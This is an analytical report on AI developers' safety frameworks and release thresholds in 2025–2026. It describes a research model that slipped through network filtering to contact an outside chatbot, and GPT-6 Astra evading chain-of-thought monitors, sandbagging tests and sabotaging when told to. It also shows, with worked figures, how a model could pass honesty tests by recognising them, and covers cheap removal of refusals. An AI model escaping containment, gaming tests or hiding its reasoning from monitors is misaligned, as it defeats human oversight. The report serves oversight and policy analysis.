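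OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. At first, only a small group of testers could use it for advanced cybersecurity work. The delay and restriction of a major product are fairly good evidence that the threshold influenced the company. They are weaker evidence that the safeguards were adequate, since OpenAI set the standard, built the safeguards and judged them sufficient in less than four weeks.

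The published results were mostly encouraging. Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in a set of attempted cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI had classifiers and monitoring to catch some of the requests that weren't refused. The company also built a test modelled on the July incident, with tasks so hard that a model might attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving them. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried to do so in 56 percent of the tests and Astra never did. The difference may partly reflect Astra's better ability to recognise that it was being tested.

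However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. OpenAI's monitors read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. Astra was better at controlling what it wrote there and less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could underperform on tests without detection and sometimes complete acts of sabotage. OpenAI had seen this mainly when testers asked for it, but the result still weakens a safeguard the company had come to rely on much more since July.

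### The September pause

On 20 September, during a training task that involved searching for information, an internal research model found a gap in the network filtering and sent a question to an outside chatbot. The question was apparently harmless, but the model was supposed to be offline, and OpenAI had spent the previous two months strengthening the barriers.

The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. According to TechSpot, the automatic shutdown then failed, and the run went on for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand. Under the rule OpenAI had published in August, staff who could not dismiss such an alert within 30 minutes should have paused the work. The August design was also supposed to prevent a single compromise from giving access to the internet, but a single gap seems to have allowed it.

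OpenAI stopped training its most capable models, evaluating them, and running them with tools until 1 October. During the pause, the company added blocks at two independent layers of the network. It also decided to start a new training run with better alignment rather than resume training the model involved.

The framework did not clearly require this pause. A failed control triggered it, and nothing suggests that the model had reached a new threshold. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) attributed the escape to a configuration error. According to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, OpenAI said in late October that it had resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models, with no internet access during frontier training.

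### The rules of November 2026

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated 18 November 2026, sets out different protections for three stages in a model's life. A model can move to the next stage only after a safety review of both the model and its safeguards.

| Stage | What the model can reach | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Isolated environments, with no live internet access in training | Isolation and monitoring |
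| Staff use | The internet, internal messages, source code and company infrastructure | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
| Release | Whatever customers connect it to | Alignment, classifiers and investigation of misuse afterwards |

The research stage, which used to attract the least attention, now has the tightest containment. 日本時事新聞 reports three reasons: models in research have not finished their safety training, researchers sometimes use them in far larger groups than customers do (OpenAI set 10,000 agents to work on the mathematical Navier–Stokes problem), and training involves vast numbers of actions that no person looks at individually. OpenAI does not believe that alignment alone can yet prevent harm at this stage, so it relies on three layers of isolation, which teams of its strongest models continually try to break through.

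A central system called the Control Room can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. It acts on the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher has not built a stop function into a program. If the Control Room fails, frontier model output also stops. This addresses what went wrong in September, but the 35 seconds begin only when a person or an automatic monitor gives the order. In September the alert alone took up to 15 minutes. If someone had ordered a halt when they acknowledged the alert, the new system would have ended the run about 19 minutes after the escape, rather than more than two and a half hours after it.

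OpenAI treats staff use as a separate step because the model is no longer isolated once staff can use it. Before allowing staff use, OpenAI tests whether the model evades security restrictions, replays records of past programming work to see how it behaves, and checks how easy it is to monitor. The 2025 framework had a similar requirement for some models with High capability, but the new review applies to frontier models generally. For its most capable models, OpenAI adds outside testing before release.

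The November rules also include safety cases. During the pause, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because nobody can yet make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. A training run will therefore probably need a written safety argument, though perhaps a less rigorous one than an aviation regulator would require.

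If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training or withhold a model. The company judges how much evidence is enough. The Safety Advisory Group may examine decisions at each stage, and a board committee oversees them. The published rules do not show how demanding these reviews are, but the outside assessors OpenAI has begun to embed in the company may be able to tell.

### Whether the framework has changed

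The November rules do not replace or formally amend the Preparedness Framework, whose latest edition appears to be Version 2, from April 2025. OpenAI had said it would "evolve" the framework, with a broader approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the current version. In August, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) described this more strongly, as a rewrite of OpenAI's whole rulebook. In late September, OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify its new training practices.

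OpenAI therefore has two sets of rules. The framework's if-then commitments are based on a model's capabilities, while the November rules are based on where the model is and what it can reach. The November rules fit the incidents of 2026 better because they cover a research model that has crossed no threshold, like the one that escaped in September.

The November rules are also easier to change than the framework, which has numbered versions and a change log, and whose amendments go through the Safety Advisory Group. The rules mostly describe what OpenAI does now, and a description can go out of date without anyone breaking a promise. Similarly, OpenAI has described the Critical safeguards it used for Astra but has not written a general standard into the framework. Until it does, it will be unclear what must be in place before development of the next Critical model can continue.

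## Google DeepMind and xAI: thresholds in words and thresholds in test scores

OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models, describe their thresholds in words and then judge whether a model fits the description. In 2025 xAI, the developer of Grok, instead made release depend on two test scores. Outsiders can check a score more easily than a judgement, but a company can reach a score without making its model safer. xAI dropped both thresholds in June 2026.

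### Google's critical levels

Google calls its main thresholds Critical Capability Levels. To set one, it works out how a model could cause severe harm and identifies the minimum abilities the model would need. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has five, each with a recommended security level based on RAND's scale.

| Critical level | What the model can do | Recommended security |
|---|---|---|
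| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Help people with low to medium resources enough to cause extra harm "at severe scale" | 2+ |
| Cyberattacks | Help enough with high-impact attacks to cause extra harm on that scale | 2+ |
| Harmful manipulation (exploratory) | Systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations | 2+ |
| Acceleration of AI research | Has already made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate | 3 |
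| Automation of AI research | Do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost | 4 |

"2+" is RAND's SL2 with extra protection against insiders and well-resourced groups without state backing. Google thinks states might want to steal a model that greatly helps with cyberattacks. It still recommends only 2+ for such a model, because defenders could adapt after a theft and stronger security would slow innovation.

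Google looks for these abilities with early-warning evaluations, which test a model on specific dangerous scenarios. Testers give the model tools and extra computing power to approximate what people might later build with it. Google also sets an alert threshold slightly below each critical level, to identify models that might reach that level before the next full assessment.

Google carries out a full assessment before it first releases a new model outside the company. It can skip the assessment for a release to a small group of trusted testers if it would accept the risk even from a model that had reached a critical level. A later version of the same model needs a new assessment only if it is clearly more capable and Google believes the improvement could undermine its case that the risk is acceptable.

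When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google estimates how close it is to the critical level and draws up a response plan, usually involving more safeguards. If Google decides the model is still far from the critical level, it may raise the alert threshold instead. This makes sense if the original tests were too easy, but it also lets Google raise a threshold when it should be adding safeguards.

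When a model reaches a critical level for misuse, Google needs a safety case and internal approval before release, but it can keep developing the model without deployment safeguards. For AI research, the same requirement also covers risky internal uses. A model reaches the acceleration level only once it "has been used" to speed up progress, so Google might not strengthen its security until the model was already well worth stealing.

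### What changed between versions

Google published version 1.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024, four days before the Seoul summit. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) presented it as preparation for risks beyond those of existing models. The framework covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research, according to AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*.

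Version 2.0 came out on 4 February 2025, just before the Paris summit. AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* lists deceptive alignment among its risks, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing others. SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind expands frontier AI safety framework* (2025) reported that version 3.0, in September 2025, added harmful manipulation and extended safety reviews to models that might resist shutdown. OpenAI had removed persuasion from its own tracked risks five months earlier.

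In version 3.1, from April 2026, Google introduced Tracked Capability Levels for harm that is significant but less than severe. One of the two levels covers weapons. A model reaches the other if it understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". Google must then periodically assess the risk, including from high-risk internal use. The "cannot rule out" test puts the burden of proof on the company, as Anthropic's 2024 policy did.

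The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the new levels and the stricter security, but criticises the continued reliance on internal judgement. It also calls the new governance section thin. That section is a single paragraph and does not specify who at Google decides whether a risk is acceptable.

### Promises that depend on other developers

Google argues that some safeguards protect society only if all relevant developers adopt them. Its security levels are therefore recommendations for the whole field. Google may accept weaker security for its own model if other developers protect similar models at the same level, or if it thinks the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks.

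If another company's public model has reached the same level and has weaker safeguards, Google can also count this in a release decision as a reason to think its own model adds little risk. A rival's release can lead Google to weaken its safeguards but cannot change the threshold, because Google measures harm from misuse against a world without generative AI. The same is true of OpenAI's biology threshold. Unlike OpenAI, Google does not promise to acknowledge publicly when it relaxes its requirements because of a rival.

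### The late documents for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in late March 2025 without a model card, its term for a system card. Critics accused the company of breaking its promise to the White House to report on significant new models. Tulsee Doshi, who led the Gemini product, told TechCrunch that the release was experimental. She said Google had already tested the model for safety and would publish a card when the model became generally available.

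Google published its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on 16 April, promising regular reports on dangerous capabilities, "including one coming soon". By 9 May, Google had removed that promise from the introduction to the updated *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025). It still promised a detailed technical report once the 2.5 series was generally available, and it published *Gemini 2.5* (2025) on 17 June, about twelve weeks after the public first got access to the model.

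In August, 60 British members of parliament accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was keeping them, and that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had examined the model.

The June report was on time under Google's reading. But the White House text does not distinguish between experimental and general releases, and a model can be just as dangerous under either label. The Seoul text supports the critics less because it sets no deadline for publishing a model's test results. Google's own framework is weaker still, since even the 2026 version commits the company only to "aim" to inform governments if a model reaches a critical level and poses a material, unmitigated risk to public safety.

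Google has since published more detailed results, including a separate *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). The model card for Gemini 4 Argon is dated 13 October 2026, the day Google made the model available to everyone. Google launched a stronger model, Gemini 4 Carbon, on 28 October. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* index, updated on or after 5 November, listed Argon but had no separate entry for Carbon among the recent cards. If Google treats Carbon as a version of the same model, its framework may not require a new full assessment.

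### How close recent models have come

In the June 2025 report, Google said Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not reached the critical level. Google responded by speeding up its work on safeguards. In February 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro had also passed the alert threshold but not reached the critical level, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*.

Google was more cautious with Argon. On 30 September it withheld the model from the public, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). It first gave access to a select group of cyber defenders through what it calls the Fairwind Program. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that they could use the model without its usual guardrails. Google said Argon had found a critical flaw in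 software used by hospitals worldwide. The same skill would help an attacker, so early access gave defenders time to find and fix flaws.

The head start lasted 13 days, until *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced access for developers, businesses, scientists and consumers. Two weeks later, *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) advertised state-of-the-art cybersecurity abilities.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research, although AI was automating some parts of the work. METR estimated that same autumn that the pace of Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled. The two companies may differ, but Google has not put a number on "substantially", so nobody can tell how far below its threshold Google thinks it is.

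### xAI's two numbers

xAI began with blanks. xAI's *RMF Draft* (2025), an outline of a risk management framework dated 10 February 2025, left the choice of tests and thresholds to a later version. In a second *RMF Draft* (2025), dated 20 February, xAI gave the threshold for a virology test as "X% (e.g. 15%)". This was apparently the most that Grok should score with its safeguards on. Expert virologists averaged 22.1 percent on questions in their own specialities, and the best language models of January 2025 scored 35.4 percent.

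Scores on that test have since risen a great deal. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, later measured a score of 52.0 percent for an unreleased OpenAI model. That model outscored every expert who had taken the test, as Gemini 3.1 Pro had already done. If a company had used a score of 35 percent to decide which models needed stronger protection, that threshold would probably no longer distinguish between leading models.

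xAI missed its own deadline of 10 May for a final version, according to the Midas Project, as Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, reported. When xAI (2025) published the framework on 20 August, it set two conditions for deploying a model:

- The model must be dishonest less than 1 time in 2 on MASK, a public test that compares its answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie.
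- It must answer fewer than 1 in 20 "restricted" questions about biology and chemistry. xAI developed this set internally with SecureBio's help.

Both conditions concern how a model behaves, while most thresholds in other companies' frameworks concern what it can do. xAI also tested abilities, including those related to weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation in its *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), for instance. But it never set a score at which these abilities would require stronger protection. Grok could have become far better at designing a pathogen and still met both conditions, as long as it refused nearly all of the restricted questions.

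xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) reported a dishonesty rate of 43 percent on MASK. That November, xAI reported 49 percent for the reasoning mode of Grok 4.1. The newer model did worse and still passed.

In *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, ailabwatch argued that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment. The objection is strong, because MASK tests whether a model lies when a user pushes it to, which may not predict whether it would sabotage its developer. ailabwatch also noted that xAI had not reported whether it met the 1-in-20 condition, and later added a criticism of xAI for treating agentic coding as out of scope when the framework had stated that condition without exceptions.

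### How a dishonest model could pass

Suppose a model fails xAI's honesty condition because it lies 60 percent of the time under pressure. Its developer could train it on questions similar to those in MASK until it lied on only 40 percent of them. It would then pass, but it might still lie 60 percent of the time in situations that did not resemble the test. This could also happen by accident, because questions from a public test can end up in training data. OpenAI built a new cybersecurity test for Astra because of this risk.

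An instruction to be honest, which xAI lists among its safeguards, could have a similar effect. Such instructions may well make Grok more honest, but the score then measures the model with them in place, and a business building its own product on the model might use different ones.

A model could also pass by recognising the test. Suppose the same model lies 60 percent of the time normally, but only 20 percent of the time when it recognises a question as a test. If it recognises a share *p* of the questions, its measured dishonesty is 60(1 − *p*) + 20*p*, or 60 − 40*p* percent.

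| Share of questions recognised | Measured dishonesty | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | Fails |
| 20% | 52% | Fails |
| 30% | 48% | Passes |
| All | 20% | Passes |

The model needs to recognise only slightly more than a quarter of the questions, and its behaviour with real users has not changed. In the December 2025 edition of its framework, xAI (2025) acknowledged that a model might behave differently if it recognised a test, "intentionally or unintentionally", but kept the same two thresholds and made no allowance for this.

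Another weakness of the 1-in-20 condition is that attackers can try again. If each attempt had an independent 5 percent chance of getting an answer, an attacker who tried 20 times would have about a 64 percent chance of getting at least one. Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker who finds a wording that works can reuse it.

Outsiders could run MASK but not the restricted questions, and xAI could train its models on MASK. xAI did not commit to using an independent tester with new, unpublished questions. Such a tester would largely solve both problems, though a model might still recognise that it was being tested.

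### What replaced the scores

By mid-2026 xAI was part of SpaceX, and SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026) used its new name. The latest framework, which took effect on 30 June, still uses the old one. It refers to thresholds and "risk tiers" but does not define them or give any figures (xAI, 2026). The release decision now reflects "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". xAI does not explain why it removed the numbers, though it had twice said that it planned to add more.

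The new framework is better in several ways. xAI promises a full risk assessment at least once a year, and it must find the risks acceptable before continuing development as well as before release. It now considers state-sponsored attackers and insiders in its security planning, whereas in the December edition it claimed protection only against a "motivated non-state actor".

xAI also takes cyberattacks more seriously. In December it wrote that its models were less capable than a human professional and that it relied on its basic refusal policy. By June it accepted that frontier models could give meaningful help in planning and carrying out attacks.

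But xAI could now release a model that was dishonest 60 percent of the time on MASK without clearly breaking its own rules. In December, that release would have obviously broken them. The old condition did little to make Grok safe, but it was one of the few promises in any framework where an outsider could have detected a violation.

### When the company is the judge

Google avoids some of these problems by stating its thresholds in words. It can discount a result if a model seems to have recognised the test, and the Argon report examines whether the model deliberately underperformed on weapons tests. Google can also replace a test that has become too easy without changing the threshold.

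The same freedom makes it hard to show that Google has judged wrongly. If a trial found that a model doubled novices' success rate on a set of laboratory tasks, from 5 to 10 percent, one reviewer might conclude that the model had reached the critical level for weapons, because many people could use it and a single success could be catastrophic. Another might disagree, because laboratory tasks are only part of an attack. Google's definition refers to "reference scenarios" and harm at "severe scale", but the framework neither describes the scenarios nor specifies how much harm counts as severe, so both reviewers could defend their conclusions from the text.

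If Google agreed with the first reviewer, it would still have to decide whether its safeguards made the risk acceptable. It acknowledges that its assessments often involve "some level of subjective analysis", and says safeguards should be proportionate, "balancing safety with innovation". Google would decide what was proportionate and would also profit from the release.

A threshold can be numerical without depending on a particular test. Carnegie's example of a 10 percent chance that a novice succeeds describes an effect in the world, as does Anthropic's threshold of a doubling in the pace of AI progress. A company could keep such a threshold while changing its tests as models improved, and outsiders would have a definite claim to dispute. But such effects are hard to measure, as METR's study of Anthropic showed.

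## Commitments by developers who publish their model weights

Most safeguards in company frameworks depend on the developer running the model. When Anthropic found that its classifiers had not run on its contractors' platforms for eleven months, it could turn them on. A developer that publishes its model weights cannot add safeguards to the copies people have downloaded, so nearly everything it promises has to be in place before release.

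### What a developer gives up

A developer that publishes its model weights can later take down the download page but cannot recall the copies on other people's computers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made this point in July 2025 when he delayed the company's open-weight models for more safety tests.

Anyone with the weights can run the model without the developer's filters and monitoring, so the developer can't see what people ask the model, ban a user, or limit risky abilities to vetted customers. The only safeguard left is the behaviour the developer trained into the model, and further training can undo much of that. In *BadLlama* (2023), Gade, Lermen and colleagues removed the trained refusals from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200, and the model kept its general abilities.

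Publishing weights changes what a developer can promise in an if-then commitment. If a closed model turns out to be dangerous, the developer can add a filter and release it anyway. For a model intended for open release, the only fully reliable safeguard is to keep the weights private. The developer therefore has to know how dangerous the model could become after someone else retrains it.

### Meta's framework of 2025

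Meta was long the best-known American publisher of model weights, through its Llama models. It published its Frontier AI Framework on 3 February 2025, a week before the Paris summit (Meta, 2025). The framework's risk levels depend on "threat scenarios", ways someone could use a model to cause a catastrophe, such as a small group with little training producing a known biological weapon. In April 2026, Meta revised the levels in version 2, which it renamed the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. The table compares the two versions.

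| Level | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | The model would "uniquely enable" a scenario and Meta cannot reduce the risk. Stop development and limit access to a few experts | Further development could "substantially contribute" to a scenario, or release would uniquely enable one and Meta cannot reduce the risk. Develop only if risks are "within acceptable levels" |
| High | The model significantly helps with a scenario but does not enable it. Do not release; reduce the risk to moderate | Release could substantially contribute to a scenario. Release only with safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower |
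| Moderate | The model gives no significant help. Release | The model could not substantially contribute. Release |

In the 2025 version of Meta's framework, a model "uniquely enabled" a scenario only if the scenario would not occur without that model. If two companies' models could each guide a novice through an attack, neither would have uniquely enabled it, so neither would have been rated Critical. Meta also counted only "net new" outcomes, meaning ones that nobody could already achieve with existing tools. Both rules made the threshold depend on marginal risk, so a rival's release could lower the rating of Meta's next model.

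The safeguards Meta listed in 2025 included filters against misuse and blocking users by location, neither of which works on a downloaded model. The Center for AI Policy called it refreshing that a company known for promoting open-source AI had admitted some models might be too dangerous to release, but criticised Meta's framework for covering only misuse. Meta added loss of control to the framework in 2026.

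### The revision of April 2026

Meta records in its change log that the Critical level went from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations", and High from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". The rules are stricter than the new labels suggest. In 2025 Meta could already resume work on a Critical model once it had found adequate safeguards. In 2026 it still promises to continue only after validated safeguards have reduced the risk to moderate or lower, although the table in the same document uses the vaguer phrase "acceptable levels". The levels also became easier to reach. A model "substantially contributes" if it is a material factor in the outcome, even if other models could do the same. One cyberattack scenario now involves a network with typical security instead of a fully patched one with state-of-the-art protection.

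Meta also changed the baseline for its "net new" test to what people could do without general-purpose AI, so an outcome can now count as new even if competitors' models already make it possible. The change log does not mention this improvement. But Meta kept its earlier definition of an uplift study (a trial like the one with 153 novices), which lets the control group use existing AI models. The same model could therefore look dangerous under the "net new" test but harmless in an uplift study.

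For open releases, Meta now assumes that attackers can continue training the model. Before deciding whether to publish the weights, it will train the model in dangerous skills to estimate an upper limit on what the model could do. Its cybersecurity tests begin with simple hacking challenges, and the model gets ten tries at each. If the model solves fewer than 75 percent in every category, Meta rates it moderate or lower. A model can reach 75 percent with a low success rate per try. If all the challenges were equally hard and each try independent, 13 percent would be enough, because 1 − 0.87¹⁰ is about 0.75. If the model reaches 75 percent in any category, Meta treats it as High until the company has run harder tests, such as breaking into a simulated company network without triggering an alert.

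Meta's biology example suits open-weight models less well because it measures refusals, which an attacker with the weights can train away. In the example, a model above the moderate level should respond safely to at least 80 percent of the requests in a test about biological weapons, and to 40 percent when testers use typical attacks. Meta says it may demand more if the form of release increases the risk, but it sets no separate figure for published weights.

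### Whether Meta still publishes its strongest models

Meta has published weights again since its turn toward closed models, but not the weights of its strongest models. In July 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it open-sourced (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful about what we choose to open-source'*). Meta kept the weights of Muse Spark private in April 2026, which *Life After Llama* called a significant loss for developers. In September it would not say whether it would publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.3 (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*).

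Two Meta releases in October show the current division between closed and open-weight models. On 12 October, Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) introduced the company's most capable models, which outside developers can use only through Meta's own service. Three days later, Meta published the weights of a weaker model (*Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*, 2026). Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, ranks Muse Wonder with GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, and Muse Spark Open behind the best Chinese open-weight models. He thinks the open model is probably Muse Spark 1.2 with extra safety training, rather than the newer version 1.3.

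Meta's decision to withhold the weights of its best models is not good evidence that the framework restrained it. The company also wants to sell access to its models, and commercial reasons alone could explain the decision.

Meta said Muse Spark Open met the release thresholds in its framework, which it had by then renamed again, to the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework. It gave the model additional safety training because people would run it without Meta's filters. That should help against casual misuse, but it is the kind of safeguard that *BadLlama* removed cheaply. Meta published a model card with the weights and promised the full evaluation report "soon". A late report on published weights can only influence the next release, whereas Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro could still have led to changes in a model already in use.

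Meta's licence includes rules on acceptable use, and companies with revenue above $20 million a month need separate permission to build products on the model. Lambert expects many users to ignore the licence and Meta to pursue only the worst violations. The licence may influence businesses, but it gives little protection against people already planning a crime.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

OpenAI published a more direct way to judge an open release in August 2025, alongside its gpt-oss models. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-oss the way they feared an attacker would, a method they call malicious fine-tuning.

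OpenAI researchers trained gpt-oss to stop refusing harmful requests, and then to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they used reinforcement learning on tasks related to creating biological threats and let the model browse the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it on hacking challenges in a programming environment. They then ran the retrained models through OpenAI's tests for dangerous abilities and compared them with other companies' open-weight models and with OpenAI's closed model o3.

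The retrained gpt-oss did worse than o3, which OpenAI had rated below its High threshold in both fields. It might have slightly increased the biology capabilities available from open-weight models, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights. Three outside expert groups reviewed the method.

The study is much better evidence than a refusal test, because it measures the model after its trained safeguards have been removed. OpenAI also had more expertise and better training tools than most attackers. But "worst case" overstates what any such study can establish. Future users will have better training methods and software, and they can apply them to the same weights for as long as copies exist. OpenAI's own framework treats the result of a round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do, and this study's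 result is also a lower bound.

The comparison with o3 also depends on OpenAI's judgement that o3 was below High. The margin may have been small, since OpenAI had begun treating ChatGPT agent as High for biology only the month before. The study covered two fields, so it could not rule out dangers in others. OpenAI judged its own results, although outsiders can repeat this kind of experiment on published weights if they can afford it.

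A developer whose model fails such a test has few options. If gpt-oss had reached the High level, OpenAI could not have relied on the classifiers and monitoring it uses for closed models at that level, so it would have had to weaken the model or withhold the weights.

### What Chinese developers have promised

Chinese companies publish most of the strongest open-weight models. Before the release of Muse Spark Open and a model from the American start-up Reflection, Lambert counted more than 20 Chinese open-weight models ahead of the best Western one. Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI signed the Seoul commitments, but none has published the framework it promised. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot did not sign.

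In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, signed domestic safety commitments organised by the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, an industry body (Singer, 2025, *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*). The companies promised to set up safety teams, test their models with red teams, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about their models and support safety research. Like the White House commitments of 2023, the pledge calls for testing but does not specify what a company must do about a dangerous result.

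The most detailed Chinese framework comes from Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute that also publishes model weights. The laboratory released its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* in July 2025 with Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety. The framework sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for intolerable risk, in areas such as cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control. In its first tests, the laboratory found no model past a red line but could not rule out that most had passed the yellow line for biological and chemical risks. The framework does not bind the companies whose models the laboratory tested.

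### What Moonshot left out of Kimi K3.1 Pro

A developer that can't rely on filters or monitoring can try to make the model itself less capable of harm. Moonshot did this by removing material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on 23 October 2026. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reported that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. The previous model had scored 33 percent.

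The removal doubled the share of the test that the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent. The model still scored 48 points higher than the previous one, compared with the 57.5 points it would have gained without the removal, so Moonshot gave up only about a sixth of the improvement. Someone choosing a free model for an attack would still have found this one far more useful than anything Moonshot had offered before.

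This is probably because hacking relies heavily on ordinary programming. A model that can read a large program, find mistakes and test its own code has most of the skills needed to exploit a flaw, even if it has seen few examples of attacks. Moonshot could not remove those skills without ruining the model for its customers.

For specialised knowledge, leaving data out of training may work better than adding safeguards afterwards. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues trained small models from scratch without text related to biological threats. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (pieces of text) about the subject. They were more than ten times as resistant as models with safeguards added after the main training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. A model trained to refuse still has the knowledge,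 but these models had never learned it. They could still use the information if someone put it in the prompt, so a search tool could supply much of what was missing.

The experiment used small models and tested knowledge more than practical skill, so its result may not carry over to Kimi. Anyone with enough computing power can train Kimi on the missing material, much of which is public. An attacker could even specialise the model more narrowly than Moonshot would have and push its score above 90.5 percent. The 81 percent score is for the model as Moonshot published it. Estimating the risk of publishing it would require its score after the kind of retraining OpenAI gave gpt-oss.

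Moonshot made the weights public on 4 November, 12 days after releasing the model. Until then, the company could have withdrawn the model or added a filter if users had found a problem. Twelve days is short for outside testing, but developers could lengthen this period and agree in advance which findings would stop them from publishing the weights.

### A gap of some months

The best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models in December 2026 on an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis. Developers on both sides can use this gap in arguments based on marginal risk.

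Safeguards on a closed model delay misuse until people can download a model with the same abilities and no safeguards. A developer who argues that its safeguards therefore achieve little underrates this delay. A few months give software companies time to fix flaws found with a closed model, and Google's Fairwind Program gave defenders a head start of less than two weeks. The delay is worth less against biological weapons, because new vaccines and better detection usually take longer to develop. In both cases, the expected release of an open model is a reason to use the time well, and it doesn't justify dropping the safeguards early.

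To judge what publishing a model's weights would add to attackers' abilities, it is fairer to compare the model with weights that are already public, as in OpenAI's study, than with closed models. Attackers can use a closed model only through its filters and monitoring, and the company can ban them, so publishing weights can add risk even if closed models already have the same ability.

Comparing each new model with the best existing open-weight model still allows risk to build up. If every developer may publish a model that scores up to 3 points higher than that on a test of dangerous ability, ten releases could raise the best score by 30 points, though no developer added more than 3. Since nobody can recall published weights, the baseline never falls. A fixed baseline would show the whole 30-point increase.

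### The case for openness

Publishing weights also makes some safety promises easier to check. Meta argued in 2025 that it lets the wider community assess a model's abilities independently. Outsiders could not verify METR's findings about Anthropic because of the redactions, and they could not run xAI's restricted questions. By contrast, anyone with the necessary computers can test Kimi K3.1 Pro, retrain it and publish the result without asking Moonshot. Researchers who study how models work also need access to weights, and most of them do not work at a leading developer.

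Zuckerberg makes a political argument. ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026) reported in August on an essay in which he calls a balance of power the foundation of safety. In *The Future is for Everyone*, he warns against treating AI as so dangerous that only an extreme concentration of power can make it safe, since hoping for a benevolent absolute power has not worked well in the past. This is a serious objection to letting a few companies decide who may use the best models, particularly when they also judge their own safeguards.

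How far the balance-of-power argument justifies publishing weights depends on whether wide access helps defenders as much as attackers. In cybersecurity it may, because the owner of a program can use the same model to find its flaws, although many organisations are slow to install fixes. With biological weapons it doesn't, because well-meaning users of a capable model, however many there are, can't undo the harm done by one group that releases a pathogen. Meta accepts this in principle, since its framework allows it to withhold a model. The argument also applies to Meta itself, which keeps the weights of Muse Wonder and gives everyone else a weaker model.

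## Commitments given legal force in California and the European Union

Until 2026, a developer that broke its own safety framework risked its reputation but no specific legal penalty. California's SB 53 (the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act) changed this on 1 January 2026 by requiring the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it. In the European Union, developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce severe risks, and most leading Western developers have signed a code of practice that explains how. Lawmakers in both places let the companies decide much of what these duties involve.

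### What SB 53 requires

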